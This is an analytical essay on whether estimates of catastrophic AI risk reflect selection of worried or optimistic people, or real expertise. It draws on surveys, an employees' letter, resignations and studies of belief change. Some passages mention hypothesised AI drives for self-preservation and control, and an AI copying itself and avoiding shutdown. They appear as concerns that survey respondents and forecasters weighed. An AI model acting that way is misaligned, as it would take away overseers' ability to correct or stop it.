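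The field's largest funder has made some effort to find arguments it had missed. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) describes a competition that awarded $225,000 for new considerations that could influence the funder's views on AI timelines and risk in either direction. The prize money is about a thousandth of what Open Philanthropy has given to AI work since January 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the larger sum presumably supports technical research, which can produce reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

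### Do safety researchers gain from high estimates?

Selection for concern doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but some critics also accuse safety researchers of inflating the danger for money and status. Defenders answer that anyone who wanted to be rich would have used the same skills in almost any other job. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Safety researchers inside AI companies earn far more than doctoral students, so this defence is strongest for researchers in universities and non-profits.

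Low pay is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers are motivated by greed, but it strengthens the case that they are selected for concern, because the people most willing to accept low pay are probably those most worried about AI risk.

People who did not take a job for the money can still have a stake in keeping it. An organisation founded to prevent an AI catastrophe loses its purpose if its staff conclude that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and a person known for a decade of warnings would find it embarrassing to withdraw them. Job security is probably a weaker motive than reputation, because engineers and managers with these skills can find work elsewhere more easily than they can transfer a reputation.

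Concern for status can push stated estimates up or down. Most readers of a forum on existential risk already consider the subject important, and a high estimate confirms their choice of career. A researcher who advises a government or wants a university post may prefer a lower estimate that sounds less extreme. Which pressure is stronger probably varies by researcher.

Arguments from incentives are also easy to reverse. AI companies profit if the public believes their products are safe, and a critic could accuse specialists in climate change or nuclear war of exaggerating for the same reasons as safety researchers. Because the accusation applies equally well to every group, it cannot show which group is wrong. It would be stronger with evidence that people's estimates change with their incentives, for example if safety researchers regularly gave lower estimates of risk after moving to other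 work.

The summit survey offers a little evidence on whether attendees mainly wanted to protect their field. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on its central concern, the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals take control, whereas people protecting their field would be expected to ask for more. Attendees who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for nearly all of that result, and some people may have misunderstood the question. Asked which three areas most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked higher, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. People in the field also work on these subjects, so self-interest remains possible.

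Selection may also have lowered the estimates of outside forecasters, if those who came to see AI as a grave danger took jobs in AI safety. Unless a great many left, this could explain only a small part of the eightfold gap between domain experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in 2022. If the most worried tenth of a pool left, and the spread of opinion was the 1.5 used in the entry model, the pool's median odds would fall by about 17%. Departures alone could produce the eightfold gap only if more than four-fifths of the original forecasters had left.

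## The case that AI builders are selected for optimism

People who expect AI to end in disaster have a reason not to build it. Critics of the AI companies argue that this skews opinion among builders, the people who found or run companies developing frontier AI or do capability research there. Graduates who expect disaster choose other work, and engineers who come to expect it resign. Those who stay have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on the work continuing. If the critics are right, builders' assurances that the risk is small deserve as much suspicion as safety researchers' warnings that it is large.

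In the entry model, a mild reluctance among worried people to join a field lowered the field's median risk estimate from 3% to 1%, even though nobody in the field was dishonest or badly informed.

Resignations are the most visible part of this selection. Jacob Coxon, whose departure from Anthropic set off the dispute of September 2026, had worked there for four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left without any shares because staff must stay six months before they vest. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares.

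Shares that vest over time keep some worried people in their jobs, which makes the company's average estimate of catastrophic risk higher than if they left. But the shares also give those people a reason to persuade themselves that the work is safe.

Resignations alone probably change the average opinion little, since losing even the most worried tenth of a group lowers its median odds of catastrophe by only about 17%. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a LinkedIn count of 5,567 Anthropic employees in July 2026, so a tenth would mean more than 550 people resigning out of alarm. If builders are much more optimistic than other people who know as much, most of the difference must come from who joins or from how the job changes people's opinions.

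### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists can end up building AI even if everyone who considers building it is unbiased and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. Whenever any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about the action determines whether it happens. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

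Suppose that an action has a true value V\*, and that each of N people estimates this value with an independent random error. F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(d) is the chance that an error is no larger than d. If V\* is negative, nobody should act, but the chance that at least one person mistakenly thinks the value is positive is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ.

With V\* = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single person would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of twenty.

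The same reasoning applies to estimates of risk. Suppose that twenty people are thinking of founding an AI company and that the true risk of catastrophe is 10%, which is −2.197 in log-odds. Each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit, and the errors average out to zero. The lowest of twenty draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.867 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages

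−2.197 − 1.867 = −4.064,

or about 1.7%. The person who holds it is the likeliest of the twenty to build. At the other end, the most worried person's estimate averages −0.33, or 42%. The more people there are, the lower the lowest estimate tends to be. It averages 3.4% with five people and 0.9% with a hundred.

Now suppose that each of the twenty would build if they thought the risk was below 2%. None of them would build if they knew the true figure. One person acting alone would mistakenly build only 4.5% of the time, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of the twenty would. Those who did build would typically estimate the risk at about 1.3%, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

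These numbers depend on the errors being independent. People who consider founding AI companies read many of the same papers and talk to each other, so they probably share some of their mistakes. If half the variance in their errors were common to all of them, the lowest estimate would average 2.9% instead of 1.7%. A lone optimist also needs investors and a large staff to build a frontier system, although those people may be optimists too.

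Someone who understands the curse can correct for it. Experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth because they know winning suggests they have overestimated it. A would-be founder could likewise ask what to believe about the risk, given that other capable people have declined to build. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that even in a group of four, each person should demand a much higher estimated benefit before acting than if they alone could act.

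Another remedy is to decide by majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act could skew it, since some people are unable to act only because they once judged the project a bad idea and gave it up. A poll of AI companies on whether to keep building would have this flaw, because it would leave out everyone who decided against founding one.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against a rule of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. This dispute is about whether bold people should act, which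 has little bearing on whether their estimates are typical. Someone who goes ahead when everyone else holds back will usually have an unusually low estimate of the harm.

### Overconfident entrants

The curse arises from random error, but people who enter competitive markets may also make a systematic one. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran an experiment in which participants chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. Chance determined the winners in some rounds and skill in others. More people entered when skill determined the winners, apparently because many overrated their own skill. This difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had selected themselves in the same way, a mistake known as reference group neglect.

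Surveys of entrepreneurs show a similar pattern. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) found that 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs odds that high.

It is uncertain whether these results apply to AI. In later experiments by Moore and others, too many people entered markets where the task was easy and too few where it was hard, because people tend to think they are worse than others at hard tasks. Making a superhuman AI safe is presumably a hard task. Grieco and Hogarth dispute that overconfidence explains excess entry at all. They argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and report an experiment that supports this.

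Confidence that a company will succeed is also different from confidence that its technology is safe. A founder can expect to beat every competitor and still think the product might kill people. Overconfidence would be more relevant if people at each company believed it was safer than similar companies, just as the entrepreneurs believed their own businesses were more likely to succeed than similar ones.

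### What builders say about the danger

Several leaders of AI companies give substantial estimates of risk, which would be surprising if the companies simply selected for low ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10–30% from Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started xAI. It also lists an estimate of less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years. The people on the list had different outcomes in mind, so small differences between their estimates mean little. But even the bottom of Amodei's range is twice the median estimate of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

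Some founders had identified AI's dangers before they started their companies. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, recalls that Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. According to the L.A. Times, the debate over AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to create Anthropic. In a statement quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Anthropic has since said that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably safe, and that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy systems they cannot trust.

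Coxon went further when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear in private.

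Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, gave his own estimate of over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further posts. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction.

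These posts are weaker evidence about builders than they look. Hubinger and Marks are safety researchers at AI companies, as was Alex Turner, who also backed Coxon, until he left Google DeepMind in June. The case that safety researchers are selected for concern therefore applies to all three. Coxon was a builder, but he is one of those who left. Colleagues who thought he was wrong may have seen little reason to say so in public.

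Marks's remark about seniority is one employee's impression. If it is accurate, it matters more because an AI company's senior staff include its founders and heads of capability research. Coxon's claim about private fear is also hard to check, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz criticised him for offering no specific evidence of negligence (Fortune (2026)). Axios offers some support for his claim, since its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened. If Coxon is right, builders give lower figures in public than they believe.

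### The employees' letter

Many more people signed an earlier open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It soon had 1,224 signatures. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

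The share of staff who signed differed widely between companies. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's share is five times Google's. Anthropic may attract or keep more worried people, or its staff may have found it easier to sign after their chief executive did. The organisers may also have reached some companies better than others.

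The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a random sample of employees, just as the audience at Harvard was not a random sample of the public. The 96% of staff at these companies who did not sign did not necessarily oppose the letter, since some may not have seen it and others may have feared for their careers. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), made on the day of publication, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous, which suggests that signing such a letter by name can feel risky.

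A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. According to thezvi, the wording lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. Signatories' comments show wide disagreement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter does show that hundreds of people work at frontier AI companies and publicly acknowledge a serious danger, which would be hard to explain if the companies hired only people who dismissed it.

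### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics explain such statements differently, arguing that talk of danger sells the product. A system that might end humanity must be very powerful, they reason, and investors and customers pay for power. The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development helped AI companies in this way, because such doom-laden talk makes them seem much more powerful than they are (TechYes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*). Others suspect the companies of inviting regulation that large incumbents can afford and new competitors cannot.

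If this is right, builders could privately think the risk is negligible while publicly putting it at 10% or more, so their high figures would not be evidence against selection for optimism.

Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly seems a poor way to profit from them. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo doubted that he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic went public. Nobody had offered Thomas that trade, so his promise is weaker evidence than Coxon's actual loss.

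If the warnings were marketing, builders should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon says they sound more frightened in private. Warnings can also be bad for business. The L.A. Times reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has cited catastrophic risk in urging AI companies to pause, and has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. A company could still gamble that weaker rules would pass and help it against smaller rivals. Marketing may explain part of what the companies publish, but it is a poor explanation for why an employee resigned when doing so cost him his shares.

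Builders could also be sincere and wrong. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News that programming a computer and seeing it come to life is "very seductive". He thinks people who have achieved something new find it easy to predict limitless progress, including catastrophic progress. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims about extinction need to be falsifiable. Her scepticism also shows that people who leave AI companies are not always more worried than those who stay.

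### Two beliefs that lead people to build

If Lin is right, building AI attracts people who overrate its power, and that would tend to raise their estimates of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that AI will soon stall has less reason to join a frontier company, but also less reason to fear what it makes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving out any path in between, a person who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at

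0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Someone who gives rapid progress a 90% chance should put the risk of catastrophe at 9.2%. The second person is more likely to join an AI company and estimates more than twice the risk, though the two agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

The other belief that leads people to build AI is that their own participation helps. They may think they can make AI safer from the inside, or that a careful company should reach the frontier before a careless one. Marks says he chose his own job for the first reason. He attributes the behaviour of AI developers in general to a mixture of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals.

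This belief can lower estimates of risk, for example if builders trust their own safeguards too much. If the second person in the example thought that good safety work would halve the danger in both scenarios, their estimate would fall from 9.2% to 4.6%, not far above the first person's. But the belief does not have to lower estimates, since someone might join because they think the risk is 30% if they stay out and 25% if they take part. Fear of rivals may even raise an estimate, because a person who expects reckless companies to build AI anyway has more reason to worry.

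The public positions of AI company leaders fit this combination of beliefs. In 2023 these leaders supported a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that Musk was the only one of them who supported the letter asking for a pause.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but founders of AI companies often think it matters a great deal who builds AI. The unilateralist's curse then applies to founders' estimates of their own company's effect, which they are most likely to misjudge. Suppose that twenty would-be founders all put the risk at 25%, and that one more company would actually raise it by one percentage point by speeding up the race. Each of them estimates this effect with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. There is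 a 97% chance that at least one wrongly expects to reduce the risk, and the most hopeful of the twenty expects on average to reduce it by almost 0.9 points. If that person founds the company, its founder would be optimistic about the company while still putting the risk from AI at 25%.

Coxon described something similar. He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia could help justify pressing ahead.

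### Industry and academia compared

The two beliefs can push estimates in opposite directions, so only data can show which effect is larger. The best available comparison comes from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of authors at AI conferences. Respondents in industry and those in academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also found little difference between types of expert, although its comparison concerned AI progress.

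Respondents in industry seem to expect somewhat more good from AI than academics do, but no less disaster. Grace and colleagues asked both groups to divide 100% between five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The median for "extremely good" was 12.75% in industry and 10% among academics, and for "on balance good" it was 30% and 25%. Both groups had medians of 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

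The equal medians in industry and academia are evidence against strong selection for low estimates in industry as a whole, but they can hide moderate differences because people favour round numbers. The academics may also be optimists, since they too chose to work on AI, and comparing the two groups cannot detect a bias they share. "Industry" also covers every company whose staff publish at the main conferences, and most of these companies are not building frontier systems. Founders of frontier companies are too few to affect the median, yet the unilateralist's curse would apply most strongly to them. An anonymous poll of a random sample of frontier company staff, with separate results for senior management, capability research and safety, would be a much better test. It could also check Coxon's claim by showing whether builders give higher figures when nobody can identify them.

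## Whether concern comes from knowledge or from selection

Epidemiologists worry about pandemics more than most people do, and few would discount their warnings for that reason. They worry because they know how fast a virus can spread through a population with no immunity. Defenders of AI safety researchers explain the researchers' high estimates of risk the same way. They argue that someone who spends years studying how AI systems could come to pursue the wrong goals, and why the proposed remedies might fail, learns things that other people don't know.

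The knowledge explanation can also account for some of the evidence for selection. Suppose a student reads the case for concern, finds it convincing and applies for a job in AI safety. A survey of new recruits would find that the student was already worried on the first day. This would look like selection, even though the worry came from reading. If the arguments are good, recruiting people who find them convincing means recruiting people who have understood something about the risk. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what people believed before they encountered the arguments, which may be years before they took the job.

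This view is also compatible with low estimates from people who know a lot about AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, points out that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the subject, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. A researcher who has written an excellent paper on image recognition may never have considered whether a system more capable than its developers would let them switch it off.

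### Field's survey of AI experts

If concern comes from knowledge, AI experts who know little about safety research should be less worried than those who know a lot. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. Most of the invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 went to doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship under which Field ran the survey.

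Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
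| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" wanted AGI sooner and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that AIs will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

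Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different ultimate goals will tend to develop the same intermediate ones. Staying switched on and acquiring resources, for example, would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Field reports in the abstract that 21% of experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard the name.

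People who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. One of these terms was "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

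But the same figures could arise even if reading safety research changed nobody's mind. In the survey, 35% of respondents thought we can always turn AIs off, and 23% knew about scalable oversight. Suppose people who doubt the off switch are more curious about the subject, so 30% of them read up on oversight, compared with 10% of people who trust the off switch. The survey would then produce Field's 15% and 41%. People may read because they doubt the off switch, come to doubt it because of what they read, or do both because friends who work in AI safety encourage them. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is the identification problem again.

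The link between familiarity and concern is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of that correlation could come from the safety researchers, who are both familiar with the terms and worried. They made up 9% of the sample, and their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16.

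Knowing a field's vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of knowing its ideas. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the term means. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself, so a critic could use Field's method to argue that concern comes from ignorance of how AI systems work.

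In one part of the survey, Field assigned reading at random, which could separate the effect of learning from that of selection. Each respondent read one of four short texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the case for concern and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no significant effect from any text. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so about 22 read each text, and they spent no more than a few minutes on it. The result is a reason to doubt that a short introduction persuades sceptics, but it is weak evidence about the effect of years of study.

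### The same dispute among philosophers of religion

Philosophers have argued over a similar gap for more than a decade. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments for and against God's existence better than their colleagues do, so the gap may mean that the arguments for it are stronger than most philosophers realise. It may also be that religious people are more likely to study the philosophy of religion.

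In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and how their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 who answered all or nearly all of her questions, 61% were theists. As reasons for entering the field, 44% cited a religious upbringing or identity, 33% cited an interest in the philosophical questions, and only 7% cited a wish to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to non-belief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had gone the other way.

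Most of the theists evidently did not become theists through training in the philosophy of religion. If religious belief and theism are treated as the same thing, reversing the reported changes gives about 89 believers at the start, or 64% of the group. The net movement afterwards was slightly away from belief.

Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* reproduces an argument by Adriano Mannino that goes further, suggesting that expert knowledge favours atheism. Mannino used an earlier survey by De Cruz, in which 11.8% of respondents had moved to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% to theism. He concluded that selection explains the theist majority and that expertise seems to weaken it.

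The second conclusion doesn't account for how many people could have moved in each direction. In De Cruz's 2018 sample, about 89 people started as believers and 50 did not. Seventeen of the believers (19%) lost their faith and thirteen of the non-believers (26%) converted, so non-believers were, if anything, more likely to change sides, though the numbers are too small to make much of this difference. When a field starts with a large majority on one side, more people will usually leave that side than join it, whatever the merits of the arguments. The same would apply to a count of safety researchers who had become less worried.

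De Cruz had no comparison group of philosophers in other specialties. Many of them may also have grown up religious but lost their faith, in which case the philosophers of religion would differ mainly in having kept theirs, perhaps partly because they knew the arguments for God's existence. De Cruz once gave more weight to specialisation. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) reports that she first thought an earlier survey of how philosophers rate such arguments showed mainly confirmation bias, but a finer analysis convinced her that specialising in the field also made a difference.

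Selection matters less to a specialist than to an outsider. De Cruz argues that a Christian philosopher who entered the field because of a religious upbringing has no reason, on that ground alone, to think the arguments are worse than they seemed. The philosopher can still examine the arguments directly, but an outsider who counts specialists' opinions has to ask how those specialists entered the field. De Cruz is more troubled by the narrow range of religions that her colleagues consider. She compares them to someone who picks the best of three answers to a puzzle, then finds that the book is missing pages and originally offered thirty.

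If specialists are self-selected, the majority opinion outside their specialty is also weaker evidence. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if people choose specialties based on their beliefs, the views of philosophers at large are not a straightforward measure of the arguments' strength either. Critics of AI safety face the same difficulty if they dismiss worried specialists as self-selected but treat the lower estimates of other AI researchers as what the evidence supports.

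### What an equivalent study of AI would need

A study like De Cruz's, but of safety researchers, would be cheap and would at least show whether most of them were already worried when they first came across the arguments. But her respondents had to recall what they believed many years earlier, and people may misremember their old opinions or tell a flattering story about how they changed. A better study would ask people for estimates before they encounter the arguments, for example first-year computer science students who have read nothing about AI risk, and ask them again every year.

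The researchers would also have to follow people who leave. Suppose 200 students take a course on AI safety. Over the next five years, 30 of them become more worried and 50 become less worried, but 40 of those 50 move to other work. A survey of those still in the field would find 30 people who had become more worried and 10 who had become less worried. This would suggest that studying AI safety raises concern, when on balance it had lowered it. De Cruz's survey has the same gap because it reached only people still working in the philosophy of religion.

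Finally, the study would need a comparison group of similar students who never took the course. AI has advanced so quickly that almost everyone's estimate might rise over five years. Without a comparison group, the researchers could mistake the effect of those advances for the effect of the course.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a small study of a single evening, the Harvard event of March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The study compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

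The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The effect depended strongly on how much people had heard about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
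| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern is some evidence for learning. Newcomers heard arguments that were new to them and became more worried, while people who had probably heard them before moved less. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to reveal a trend. But the study cannot distinguish learning from persuasion by a skilled speaker, and no comparison group heard an equally skilled sceptic. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the talk. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results, so the speaker helped measure the effect of his own talk.

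The estimates from before the talk fit the knowledge explanation less well. If studying AI risk makes people worried, attendees who had read a great deal about it should have arrived with higher estimates than those who had read little, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. Self-selection could be hiding a difference, because people who know little about AI risk probably attend a talk with that title only if they are already uneasy, while people who know the subject well may attend out of professional interest even if they are calm about it.

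The audience's mean started the evening 34 points above the mean among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. An hour with a leading advocate of the case for concern raised it by about six points, less than a fifth of that gap. The two surveys differed in other ways, so self-selection does not account for all 34 points.

### Eighty hours of argument

If sceptics give low estimates because they have not engaged with the arguments, getting them to engage should raise those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after neither side had persuaded the other in its 2022 tournament. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

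The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It matched them with eleven "concerned" participants, mostly safety researchers and others who studied AI closely, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics read essays on the case for concern and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups also met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

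The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. This convergence was modest, and little of it came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the growing political response to AI as the reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error.

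Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the failure. By the end of the project, each side could list the other's best arguments in roughly the other side's terms. The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The best question they found about what might happen by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

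Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would be very hard and that society would respond to warning signs. But even for the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group gave a 32% chance and the sceptics 1%.

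These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to be in a similar position once AI was far more intelligent. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

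This last difference suggests a kind of selection that does not depend on prior worry. If people who trust long theoretical arguments are more likely to go into AI safety, the field's members will end up worried even if they had no opinion about AI beforehand. Whether that makes their estimates worse depends on how reliable such arguments are. The institute proposed testing whether people who trust these arguments make more or less accurate forecasts.

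Readers disagreed about what the sceptics' lack of movement means. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The commenter added that the sceptics had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas safety researchers would lose the sense that their work is among the most important in history. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned side's arguments will naturally be longer.

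The result counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, in which sceptics haven't heard the arguments. It doesn't rule out a stronger version, because 80 hours is only two working weeks and safety researchers may learn most of what matters over years. The institute also chose participants who firmly disagreed, and people who had never formed a view might have moved more. Adversarial collaborations don't usually change minds anyway. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

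The project also took place just after the release of GPT-4, when there was much less evidence than there is now about how advanced AI systems behave. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics' views have changed.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, before they became known for warning about its dangers, so fear of AI did not draw them into the field. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. He had previously thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Bengio joined the call for a pause in AI development that spring and turned his research towards safety. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk,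 which leaders of AI companies also supported.

Courts give extra weight to statements that harm the person making them, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Hinton and Bengio concluded that the work that made them famous might help to kill everyone, which a scientist would be very reluctant to believe. It is therefore hard to argue that they are insincere or that they were looking for reasons to worry.

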